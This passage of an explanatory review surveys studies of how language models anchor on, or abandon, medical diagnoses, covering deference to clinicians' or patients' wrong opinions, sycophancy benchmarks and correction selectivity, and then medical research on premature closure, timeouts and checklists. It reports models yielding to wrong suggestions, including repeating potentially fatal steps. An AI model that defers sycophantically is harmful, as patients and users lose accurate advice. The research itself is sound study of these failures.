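For B the terms cancel and the slope is zero. Both reasoners changed their beliefs by the same amounts, but A always moved in the direction it already leaned.

### Entrenchment in a model's own reasoning

He and colleagues applied the score to six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models predicted events, responded to opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each step of the reasoning expressed a belief.

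When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for predictions and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can accumulate over a long chain. All three negative scores came from paper reviews where the model had instructions to stick to its initial view.

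Models also made worse predictions in settings where they were more entrenched. In the settings with a score near zero, their forecasts were slightly better than random guessing, and at about 0.04 they were slightly worse. The analysis compares settings and adjusts for model, prompt and method, so something else about a setting could still produce both entrenchment and poor forecasts, although He and colleagues say they have demonstrated a causal link in forecasting. They found no such relationship for paper reviews.

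Writing style may account for some of the positive scores. GPT-4o rated the belief that the text expressed, and answers often begin tentatively and end with a firm conclusion, so a model that leaned towards yes throughout would seem to become surer. Random rating errors are a less likely explanation, because they push the score down. If GPT-4o rates an opening belief too high, the next rating will probably be lower and look like a change of mind.

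The score also misses some irrational changes. If a model became 0.1 more confident on every question, β₀ would absorb the whole change and the slope would be zero. Reasoner B also scores zero, even though its middling beliefs always fall and those changes are therefore predictable.

He et al. measured how models become more committed to an opinion as they reason within a single answer. The main limitation for studying anchoring in conversations is that the models received no new evidence, and the paper leaves responses to outside evidence to future work. A researcher could ask a model for a probability after each message and calculate the same slope, but only if the messages were a fair sample of what might happen. If every case were written so that the first diagnosis proves wrong, even an ideal reasoner's belief in that diagnosis would tend to fall.

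### Wrong diagnoses that stay wrong

A diagnosis can also persist because the model never obtains the evidence against it. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) followed 181 cases that the model could diagnose when it saw everything at once. The model started with only the patient's initial complaint and could ask for one piece of information at a time, six times. After each request, it made a diagnosis from the facts so far. The appendix identifies the main model as DeepSeek V3.2, but the body names GPT-5.5.

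A wrong diagnosis was still wrong at the next request in 572 of 630 transitions (90.8 percent), and a right one stayed right in 259 of 275. In just over half of the cases, all six diagnoses were wrong.

These figures are weak evidence of anchoring, though they resemble it. Ling requested each diagnosis in a fresh call that contained only the initial complaint and the facts collected so far, so the model could not have anchored on its earlier diagnoses. When the model chose what to ask next, its input included its previous requests and their results, but no diagnosis.

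In 300 of the 572 transitions, the model received no new information because it had repeated an earlier question or asked for something the case didn't contain. It therefore had no reason to change its diagnosis. When it did receive a new fact, the diagnosis stayed wrong in 272 of 330 transitions (82.4 percent), but many of those facts were of little use.

Ling showed the model the completed case, without the diagnosis, and had it rank the facts by usefulness. There were only 38 occasions when the model received the top-ranked fact while its diagnosis was wrong, and the diagnosis became right on 23 of them. In a further experiment, Ling took cases where the diagnosis was wrong and gave the model the top-ranked fact that it had failed to obtain. In 33 cases tested at several stages, this corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than giving the model another unused fact from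 the same case. Much of the persistence of wrong diagnoses therefore came from missing evidence, which the model used fairly well when available.

The size of a change in a model's beliefs is a poor sign of whether it has used the evidence well. Ling also asked the model to divide its probability among a fixed list of diagnoses. One patient was a 60-year-old man who had been short of breath for a year because of silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust. Three requests established that he had no fever or cough and that exertion made his breathing worse. The model's probabilities shifted a great deal, but the probability of silicosis fell by 0.05. With the three facts the model ranked highest in hindsight, including his long exposure to silica, the overall shift was slightly smaller, but the probability of silicosis rose by 0.85. Single cases like this are only illustrations,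 because the model's probabilities also varied when Ling repeated the question with identical evidence.

In another case, a fault in the test could easily be mistaken for the model sticking to its earlier answer. A 22-year-old man had a painful, swollen ring finger. The model first suggested a skin infection, then an infected joint, and was still wrong after six requests. It correctly diagnosed a torn tendon once it was told that the man's finger had caught in another player's jersey and that he could no longer bend the fingertip.

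The model's fourth request was for a blood count and markers of inflammation, as one would expect from a model anchored on infection. But its sixth was for information about fever and any history of injury. The program that supplied the facts matched them to requests largely by shared words and found no match for this one, so the model never received the detail about the jersey.

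## When another person's opinion moves the model

A message can dispute the model's diagnosis without reporting anything new about the patient. Suppose the model in the chest-pain case correctly diagnoses a torn aorta after all three messages. The clinician then says that a colleague thinks the problem is the patient's heart. This adds only the colleague's interpretation of the same pain and blood pressures.

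### How much an opinion should count

If the colleague relied only on findings that the model also has, a perfect reasoner could ignore her. With *D* for the disease, *E* for the findings and *O* for the opinion,

P(*D* | *E*, *O*) = P(*D* | *E*)

because the disease affects her opinion only through the findings. Unequal arm pressures, by contrast, tell even a perfect reasoner something new.

Models do misread findings, so an opinion can still be a good reason for the model to revise its answer. The colleague may know something that nobody has told the model, such as how the patient looks, or she may interpret the shared findings better than the model. If she explains her reasoning, the model can check it against the case.

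After the arm blood pressure readings, the odds of a heart attack against a torn aorta were 1 to 4. If the colleague picks the right one of these two diagnoses 80 percent of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the model's, her opinion that it is a heart attack has a likelihood ratio of 4 and makes the odds even. The model seldom has information about how accurate or independent an adviser is.

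Models take some account of where information comes from. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models a reference note after the models had answered a question wrongly. The models corrected themselves 7 to 15 percentage points less often when the same note appeared as the user's own claim, beginning "I think".

### A diagnosis from the start

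Patients often arrive with an explanation already in mind. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had GPT-4o-mini play patients in 1,273 MedQA cases. One version of the patient described the case neutrally. The other believed one of the wrong answer options, stressed the details that supported it and played down the others without omitting them. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose among four options.

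| Model | Neutral patient | Patient with a wrong self-diagnosis | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

The patient's own theory accounted for 81 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors, so the model chose it in about six cases out of ten. The model was therefore not guessing at random, even though its 25 percent accuracy is what random guessing would give. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the patient's theory accounted for 46.7 percent of errors. Zuo and colleagues compare these shares with the one third that chance would produce. That baseline is probably too low, because they used the most plausible wrong option as the patient's theory, and a model might favour that option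 even if the patient never mentioned it.

These models are old, and Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their unusually insistent simulated patients may exaggerate the effect. The reasoning model o1-mini lost only 2.1 points, and having it make the final diagnosis from the other models' conversations recovered most of the loss for five of the six. The study also can't separate deference from anchoring. A model may adopt the patient's theory in its first reply out of deference, then keep it because it rereads that reply.

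Clinicians' opinions can steer newer models too. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone, then again with a clinician's list added. The researchers instructed the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

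When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often on average. Some of that gain probably comes from copying. In another version, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the clinician's list without adding any argument against it, and the models then included it 5.4 points less often than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, 10.4 for GPT-5 without reasoning, and between 1.7 and 4.4 for GPT-5 at its higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

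The flawed lists also recommended next steps that could harm the patient, including some that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. Over 20 attempts per case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8 percent of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9 percent. GPT-4o repeated 29.6 percent of them in more than half of its attempts.

When the clinician's input began with an admission of low confidence, the flawed list no longer caused GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to lose correct diagnoses, and they still benefited from the good one.

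### The same wrong diagnosis from clinicians and neighbours

Presenting an opinion after the model has answered allows a cleaner test, because the researcher can see the model's initial answer. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reused the 1,035 cases from their earlier MINT test. Seven models received each case in pieces and then gave a diagnosis without seeing any answer options. The next message attributed a wrong diagnosis either to "several experienced clinicians who independently reviewed this case" or to several neighbours with no medical training, and asked the model to reconsider. The models could abstain before and after the advice.

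The table gives each model's accuracy without advice and after each kind of advice. For the correct diagnoses that became wrong after the clinicians' advice, the last column shows how many were replaced by the disease the clinicians had suggested.

| Model | No advice | Neighbours | Clinicians | Replacements matching the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.9% | 72.8% | 58.7% | 87.9% |
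| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.2% | 54.9% | 50.2% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.6% | 43.8% | 37.8% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 61.4% | 61.8% | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 44.7% | 40.6% | 20.9% | 90.6% |
| Med42-70B (medical) | 58.4% | 58.3% | 20.1% | 95.6% |
| Med42-8B (medical) | 46.2% | 42.3% | 7.7% | 96.4% |

The neighbours' advice had little effect. After the clinicians' advice, GPT-5-mini gave up about a fifth of its correct diagnoses, switching to a wrong diagnosis in 116 cases and abstaining in 43. Med42-8B gave up more than four fifths of its correct diagnoses.

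The two messages differed in wording as well as source. The clinicians had "concluded" something after independent review, while the neighbours "think" it. In a control with GPT-5-mini, Fang and colleagues kept the conversation and wording fixed and changed only the description of the source. Accuracy was 64.9 percent with clinicians and 71.8 percent with neighbours. This 6.9-point gap is about half the original 14.1, so the source matters by itself, but the wording probably accounts for much of the rest. Nobody ran this control on the medical models, which had the largest gaps.

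When simple text matching could not settle whether a diagnosis was correct, GPT-5-mini graded it. Two resident physicians checked 70 of its decisions. They confirmed only 68.7 percent of the matches it had accepted and found just one that it had missed, so the accuracy figures are probably too high. Clinicians' advice did more damage than neighbours' in all seven models even with text matching alone, so that ordering is more secure. The size of the gap is less certain, and for MedGemma-27B it shrinks from 36.8 to 25.9 points under that method.

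Giving way to the clinicians may have been rational. Suppose a model is 73 percent sure of its diagnosis and three clinicians, each with 70 percent accuracy, independently prefer the only alternative. Their combined likelihood ratio is (0.7 / 0.3)³, or about 12.7, which should reduce the model's confidence to about 18 percent. Real clinicians tend to make the same mistakes on misleading cases, so the ideal shift is smaller. But taken at face value, the message was still a reason to shift toward the clinicians' diagnosis, and the model had no information showing that the researchers had made every such panel wrong.

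GPT-OSS-20B and Med42-70B were about equally accurate without advice, but the clinicians' advice lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 6 points and Med42-70B's by 38. Uncertainty about their own answers therefore doesn't explain why some models followed the advice so much more than others. Perhaps medical training teaches models to defer to doctors, but these two models also differ in many other ways.

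### Panels of five

Fang and colleagues also described to the models five clinicians who disagreed, with one to four of them supporting the correct diagnosis. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 64.3 percent with one supporter, 72.2 percent with two, 82.3 percent with three and 90.1 percent with four. Med42-8B's accuracy rose from 19.8 to 84.7 percent over the same range.

Accuracy improved even when the number of clinicians supporting the correct answer rose from one to two, which still left most of the panel wrong. Bayes' rule predicts this because, if the clinicians are equally reliable, opposing votes cancel. A four-to-one majority for the wrong answer then counts as three net votes, and a three-to-two majority counts as one.

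Part of the improvement over cases where all the clinicians agree on the wrong disease comes from the advice mentioning the right one. In a control that kept the earlier conversation fixed, GPT-5-mini scored 59.4 percent when the advice named only the wrong diagnosis and 82.9 percent when it named both diagnoses without saying how many clinicians supported each. Accuracy fell to 62.4 percent when the advice added that only one clinician in five supported the right diagnosis.

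### Suggestions that nobody vouches for

Some models change a correct answer even when the suggestion isn't attributed to an expert. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) spread the options of medical multiple-choice questions over several messages. The model first chose between the correct answer and one wrong option. Each later message presented another wrong option and asked the model to stick or switch. A single switch ended the conversation and counted as a failure.

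Across 17 models, average accuracy on MedQA was 57.4 percent when all the answer options appeared together and 41.0 percent when they appeared one at a time. GPT-5.2's accuracy barely changed, from 90.5 to 89.8 percent, while GPT-4o's fell from 85.5 to 80.0 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 73.6 to 56.3.

Three Qwen 3 models account for much of the average loss. They finished with about 6 percent on MedQA and 13 percent on the other two question sets. Choosing by coin toss would give 12.5 percent after three choices and 6.25 percent after four, so these models may have been answering almost at random. Without them, the average loss on MedQA is about 7.5 points instead of 16.4.

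Guo and colleagues also removed the correct option and tested whether models would stay with "none of the above". GPT-5.2 kept that answer to the end in 69.5 percent of MedQA questions and about 49 percent of the questions in each of the other sets. They report that models lose these abstentions faster than correct answers, but the baseline figures in their abstention table are identical to those in their accuracy table, so the size of that difference is unreliable.

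### Why counting changed answers is not enough

The rate at which a model changes its answers doesn't show which changes were improvements. A model that never revises would get a perfect score for resisting wrong suggestions but keep every mistake it made, while a model that always yields would correct every mistake someone pointed out but abandon every right answer someone disputed.

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) measures correction selectivity, the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. It has 600 multiple-choice items and applies three kinds of pressure: doubt, an appeal to authority, and an explicit wrong suggestion. Sinha tested seven assistants and found that being willing to change its answer did not by itself make a model selective.

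In an invented example, four models each receive 100 correct suggestions after wrong answers and 100 wrong suggestions after right answers. A simple score for a model's selectivity is the percentage of correct suggestions it accepts minus the percentage of wrong suggestions it accepts.

| Model | Correct suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Answers changed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
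| Never revises | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Always yields | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| Weighs suggestions | 80 | 20 | 50% | 60 |

The last two models change their answers equally often, but only one of them benefits. Even that model can lose accuracy if people mostly challenge answers that are right. Suppose it starts with 90 right answers out of 100, and someone disputes all the right ones and corrects all the wrong ones. It gives up 18 right answers, fixes 8 wrong ones and ends with 80 right.

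Guo and colleagues tested models that had correctly chosen "none of the above" by then offering them either the right answer or another wrong one. On difficult cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, GPT-5.2 accepted 92.9 percent of the right answers and 20.1 percent of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 94.4 percent of the right answers but also 53.0 percent of the wrong ones. Selectivity, the difference between the two rates, is therefore 73 points for GPT-5.2 and 41 for GPT-4o.

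Counting changed answers without regard to direction can make helpful changes look like a fault. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) examined how answers changed when users objected, and separated changes from wrong to right from changes from right to wrong. According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), the overall "sycophancy" rate was close to 58 percent, but most of those changes were corrections. Simple objections produced the most corrections, while objections with citations produced the most new errors.

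The wording of an objection also affects which models change their answers most often. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models on 240 short moral scenarios and compared each reply with a control reply from the same conversation without the objection. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control. When the user only questioned the answer, the increase was 4.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with an increase of 13.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion and 21.7 when the user only questioned the answer. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated.

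Models also change answers when nobody objects. On some of Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26 percent of its answers just because the user asked again. A test that didn't include repeating the question as a control would count all of those changes as yielding to the user's opinion.

### Stubbornness and yielding in the same models

Lopez and colleagues measured both errors directly. They took conversations in which the model had listed the correct diagnosis among its candidates and asked it to pick one. A clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had picked wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had picked correctly. The clinician added no new findings in either case. The last column uses the same subtraction as the invented example.

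| Model | Accepted the correct argument | Accepted the wrong argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0 |
| Qwen3-80B, instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 41 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 20 |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-80B in thinking mode were about equally poor at distinguishing correct arguments from incorrect ones, although GPT-4o agreed with almost anyone and Qwen3-80B with almost no one. Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead, but it also made the model reject most correct arguments. A test that measured only resistance to incorrect arguments would have missed the second effect.

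The two percentages for each model come from different cases, and the cases it first got wrong may be harder. With reasoning, GPT-5 may have made fewer easy mistakes, leaving a harder set to correct. The drop from 86 to about 27 percent may therefore overstate the effect of reasoning on GPT-5's resistance to correction.

In 20 of the 21 configurations, models accepted plausible wrong diagnoses more often than weak ones. Adding supporting reasons to a bare assertion had mixed effects. It raised the rate at which GPT-5 without reasoning accepted a wrong diagnosis from 16.5 to 45.7 percent, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 73.9 to 42.9 percent. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have prompted Claude to examine the claim more critically.

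Ma and colleagues also measured both errors, keeping a wrong answer and abandoning a right one. They gave the models a reference note when the answer was wrong and a user's unsupported objection when it was right. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 60.7 percent of its wrong answers but abandoned 70.5 percent of its right ones. Qwen3-8B did better overall, since it corrected slightly fewer wrong answers (53.7 percent) but abandoned far fewer right ones (17.1 percent).

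They then trained the models to hold firm against unsupported objections. This reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 the models also became worse at using evidence. On one set of factual claims, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of yielding fell by 32.9 points, but its rate of correcting mistakes also fell by about 50 points. Training for both goals at once still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations. Qwen3-8B, which started with the best balance, yielded more often on all four question sets after the training to hold firm.

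## What medicine has learned about first diagnoses and how to reopen them

Doctors also have to give up wrong diagnoses without abandoning right ones, and medical researchers have spent decades studying why they fail and what might help. Diagnostic errors are still common. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026) reports that they affect 5 to 13 percent of patients outside hospital and 5 to 23 percent of patients in hospital.

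In many of these errors, a doctor reached a plausible diagnosis and stopped looking. Researchers disagree about why doctors stop, and therefore about whether to train them to notice their biases or to teach them more about the diseases they confuse.

### Premature closure in real cases

Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, examined 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 of those patients died. The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed what had contributed to each error.

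In seven cases, they found nothing anyone could be blamed for. In the other 93, they found 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Problems with the organisation, such as poor communication, played a part in 65 percent of the errors, and problems with the doctor's thinking in 74 percent. Premature closure was the most common cause, while a lack of knowledge was uncommon.

Graber and colleagues define premature closure as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. The definition therefore covers both doctors who diagnosed too early and those who began with a reasonable diagnosis and then anchored on it.

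The researchers also knew that every diagnosis had turned out to be wrong, which can make a doctor seem to have stopped too soon. Stopping at the same point would have looked efficient if the diagnosis had been right. Such judgements may also be unreliable. In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on research into diagnostic bias, Norman (2026) cites work in which reviewers disagreed about which biases a case contained. Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers control what the doctors see.

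### How doctors reinterpret later findings

In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* (2009), Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney gave 84 family physicians a case similar to the one about the torn aorta. A 60-year-old former smoker has had chest pain on and off for a week. It began when he lifted a washing machine, and he thinks he pulled a muscle.

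Physicians who asked the right questions learned that the pain comes on when he gardens, stops when he rests, is getting worse and has spread to his right arm. His father had a heart attack at 65. All of this suggests heart disease, although the gardening is ambiguous. The muscles between his ribs are also tender, which suggests a muscle injury. The evidence is fairly balanced, but missing a heart problem could kill him, so a careful physician would check for one.

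Forty-seven of the physicians diagnosed only a muscle problem, and 45 of them sent him home with painkillers. Those 45 had asked for less information than the others (16 items on average, compared with 20) and had spent less time on the case (6.5 minutes, compared with 9).

The researchers then reviewed the case with 52 of the physicians and asked how they had interpreted each piece of information. Among those who had asked what brought on the pain, 14 of 19 in the cardiac group took the gardening as a sign of heart trouble, compared with only 2 of 22 in the muscle group. The muscle group generally thought gardening was too gentle to strain the heart but strenuous enough to hurt an injured muscle.

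They also had explanations for the other findings. One physician explained why the pain stopped at rest by comparing it to a sprain. Another explained why it got worse over several days by saying that torn muscles can get worse before they get better. Each explanation is possible, but together they meant that a pulled muscle could explain the pain whether it got better or worse. Yet all the physicians knew in principle that pain brought on by exertion and relieved by rest is typical of heart disease.

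The interviews can't show whether the diagnosis or the interpretation came first. A physician who believed that gardening is too gentle to cause heart pain would have had a reason to diagnose a muscle problem. Or the physicians may have been justifying a diagnosis they had already made.

A later experiment addressed this by giving physicians a first diagnosis and measuring how it affected their judgement. In *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012) had 102 physicians read three cases, each with two competing diagnoses. In one, a breathless patient had either heart failure or chronic lung disease. The first few findings favoured one diagnosis, and the next ones favoured neither. After each finding, the physicians rated how strongly it supported one diagnosis over the other.

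A separate group of 36 physicians rated the same findings in random order, outside any case, so they had no leading diagnosis to defend. Their average rating served as a baseline:

distortion = rating within the case − baseline rating

The difference counts as positive if it favours the diagnosis the physician currently prefers. Suppose the scale runs from −10 for lung disease to +10 for heart failure, and the baseline for a finding is 0. A physician who leans towards heart failure and rates the finding +2 has distorted it by 2 points.

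The physicians distorted the neutral findings slightly. Kostopoulou and colleagues report an average of 1.04 points for those with over ten years in practice and 1.78 for the rest. In the third case, the last findings contradicted the first. Of the physicians who had formed the intended first impression, 56 percent still held it at the end, and those who had distorted more were more likely to hold it. The 56 percent is not an error rate, because the right response depends on how strong the later findings were compared with the earlier ones.

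The rating scale researchers use can also affect the bias they are trying to measure. In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016) had 50 family physicians think aloud while rating findings from these cases. Half used a single scale running from one diagnosis to the other, and half rated the support for each diagnosis separately. Both groups were equally likely to talk up the leading diagnosis, but they differed in how often they talked down the other.

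### A misleading clue at the start or the end

If doctors settle on a diagnosis too early, a misleading clue would do more harm at the start of a case than at the end, and they would pay less attention to the information that follows it. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested these predictions with 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates.

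Each student diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. Four had a misleading clue at the beginning, four had one at the end, and four had none. In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer has liver cirrhosis, but his operation for prostate cancer five years ago may lead a student to diagnose a recurrence. The history, examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded how long students spent on each. In the table, a partly correct diagnosis counts as half a correct one.

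| Position of the misleading clue | Accuracy | Diagnosis suggested by the clue | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clue | 27% | 13% | 0.49 |
| Beginning | 11% | 33% | 0.44 |
| End | 17% | 30% | 0.46 |

The misleading clue more than doubled the share of students who gave the diagnosis it suggested, regardless of where the clue appeared. When it came first, students also spent about 11 percent less time per word than without it. Al Essa and colleagues regard this as the first direct measurement of premature closure. They reject the idea that a misleading clue makes students weigh two diagnoses, because weighing them should have slowed the students down.

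The evidence that an early clue is worse than a late one is weak. Accuracy was 11 percent with an early clue and 17 percent with a late one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students read significantly faster with an early clue than with no clue, but the analysis doesn't establish that they also read faster than with a late one. Students were also instructed to work as quickly as possible and told that "the first impression is often correct", which encouraged the behaviour the experiment was designed to detect.

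Faster reading also has more than one explanation. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that students may have kept looking for evidence, but only to confirm their first idea. Martínez and Martínez warn about this ambiguity.

Norman questions whether the students were biased, since to them the misleading clue was just another fact about the patient. A computer program that applied Bayes' rule would also move towards the wrong diagnosis when given the clue, and Norman reports that an AI model did so when asked to do the calculation for the cirrhosis case. A biased student would differ from the program only in being affected by the clue's position, and in the experiment the position made little difference to the students' answers.

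This is a strong objection to treating every wrong answer as bias, but it doesn't fully excuse the students. A previous cancer should raise the probability of a recurrence, but not necessarily enough to make it the most likely diagnosis. The lawyer also drinks heavily and has a lumpy liver, a swollen abdomen and abnormal liver tests. A student who chose prostate cancer may have given the clue too much weight, or may not have known what the other signs meant. The second explanation is a serious possibility, since accuracy was only 27 percent without any clue.

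### Biases or missing knowledge

The emergency physician Pat Croskerry is the best-known advocate of the view that biases cause many diagnostic errors and that doctors can learn to resist them. According to *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*, he attributes a considerable subset of errors to predictable tendencies in how doctors respond to a case. On this view, a doctor who knows about anchoring can notice the conditions that produce it and stop to check. Croskerry (2011) argues that this is hard to teach partly because there has long been no agreement about how people make decisions.

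Corrao and Argano (2022), in *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning*, also argue for teaching medical students about biases and about their own thinking. They accept that no single technique works against every bias and that the training has to be kept up for life.

Norman takes the opposite side in a commentary. Norman finds little evidence that teaching doctors to recognise particular biases reduces their errors, and objects that lists of biases keep growing without evidence to support the additions. Al Essa and colleagues also emphasise knowledge, despite presenting their experiment as evidence of premature closure. They argue that a misleading clue has no effect on doctors who know the disease well enough, especially if they know which findings distinguish it from similar diseases.

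*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* reports an experiment on the tendency to overrate a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, for example because the doctor has just seen a case of it. In it, 62 physicians worked on some cases and then diagnosed others that looked similar but had different causes. Physicians who knew less about the findings that distinguish the diseases wrongly repeated the earlier diagnoses more often, but only in cases where the first phase had primed them to.

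The result does not clearly support the argument. Across all the physicians, having recently seen the similar disease did not significantly change how often they made the mistake. Physicians who know more about one group of diseases may also be better diagnosticians in other ways.

Croskerry's side can cite Prakash and colleagues' study of simulated emergencies, in which first-year doctors often anchored even though they knew how the conditions present. Anchoring was associated with slower diagnosis, and it didn't become significantly less common over the year, even as the doctors' teamwork and leadership improved. But a doctor can know how a condition presents without knowing what distinguishes it from the closest alternative diagnosis. For example, someone who can describe both a heart attack and a torn aorta may not know that a difference in blood pressure between the arms makes a torn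 aorta more likely.

The two accounts are compatible to that extent, since a doctor who doesn't know what later findings mean may think they don't matter and stop looking. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* also found premature closure among the most common errors, and mentions weak diagnostic skills as a possible cause. The two accounts differ on what to do next, because a doctor who lacks the knowledge will gain little from a reminder to think again.

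### Diagnostic timeouts

A diagnostic timeout is a planned pause to review the working diagnosis. Trowbridge recommended it in 2008 in a set of tips for teaching doctors to avoid errors, along with the habit of considering the worst thing that could be wrong. Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011), in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, spell out what the doctor should ask during the pause:

- Have I been thorough?
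- Could a mental shortcut or some other bias have affected my judgement?
- Does the diagnosis have to be made now?
- What is the worst this could be?

To look for alternatives, they also suggest that the doctor ask why the illness could not be something else, or imagine that the diagnosis has already proved wrong and work out what was missed. If the diagnosis is still uncertain, they recommend writing "not yet diagnosed" in the record. In their experience, once a doctor has named a disease and passed it on, colleagues tend to discount other possibilities. For the same reason, they advise each new doctor to take the patient's history again rather than rely on the one in the chart.

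Studies of timeouts have been small, and most have not measured whether the diagnosis was right. *Leveraging diagnostic timeouts to foster interprofessional communication* (Bowen, Demeritt and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that let nurses on a 48-bed children's ward call for a timeout. Before the trial, 28 percent of the 90 nurses surveyed said that at least one of their patients in the previous eight weeks would have benefited from one. Over the next six months, nurses called 13 timeouts. Six led to further tests or examinations, and two led to more intensive care. The nurses liked the system, but the trial had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of those steps the doctors would have taken anyway.

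*Diagnostic Reboot* (Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues, 2021) tested a tool that hospital doctors used to rethink a case when the diagnosis was still uncertain 24 hours after admission. They ruled out the leading diagnosis in 3 of 7 patients with the tool and in 13 of 25 without it. Seven patients are too few to show whether the tool helped or did harm.

At another hospital, medical teams took a timeout for every child admitted with abdominal pain, to get more doctors to write down a complete list of possible diagnoses. After the timeouts began, the share of notes with such a list fell from 67 to 58 percent among trainees and from 77 to 68 percent among senior doctors. The average quality of the lists barely changed. Telling doctors to pause evidently doesn't ensure that they consider more diagnoses, or at least that they record them.

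### Checklists

Ely and colleagues describe three kinds of checklist. The first is general and covers the whole process of diagnosis, from taking a history to arranging follow-up, and includes the timeout. The second lists the possible causes of a symptom and marks the ones that doctors often miss or must not miss. The third is for a particular disease or injury. Their example for a hurt ankle lists checks of the blood supply and nerves, physical tests to perform, and injuries that doctors overlook, such as a torn Achilles tendon.

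Ely used the symptom lists in practice for two years. One patient was a 90-year-old woman with chronic lung disease whose wheezing cleared after treatment but who was still short of breath. A clinic had treated her for a flare-up of the disease four days earlier. Going through the list for breathlessness prompted a blood test and then a scan, which found clots in her lungs. Ely and colleagues warn against making too much of this success, because going through the lists often changed nothing or led to tests that found nothing.

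A randomised trial later tested slightly revised versions of these lists on 100 patients. Seven physicians worked as usual. Another seven examined each patient, gave their diagnosis and then read the relevant list aloud, usually in front of the patient. The lists had 22 possible diagnoses on average and took 80 seconds to read. The researchers checked a month later whether the original diagnoses had been right.

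Physicians with a checklist made errors in 11.2 percent of cases on average, compared with 17.8 percent for those without one. With so few physicians, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.46). The gap was wider in the emergency department, where the error rate was 19.1 percent with a checklist and 45.0 percent without. But the 45.0 percent comes from two physicians and 15 patients, and the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data.

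After reading the lists, the physicians considered 6.5 diagnoses per patient, up from 4.3, but they were not much more likely to change their minds. In 53 patients, the lists led to only one change from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, when a physician realised that a patient's swollen legs were due to medication and not to kidney failure. No physician abandoned a right diagnosis.

A checklist may help more if the doctor can then re-examine the patient. Sibbald and colleagues tested this with trainee doctors who diagnosed heart conditions on a simulator and then used a checklist. The trainees' accuracy improved if they could examine the simulator again, but not if they had to rely on what they had already heard.

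Ely and colleagues also foresaw that checklists would be harder to fit into diagnosis than into flying. Pilots read theirs aloud as a team, at an obvious moment such as before take-off. Doctors often diagnose alone, and the process can stretch over days or months with no natural point at which to stop and check.

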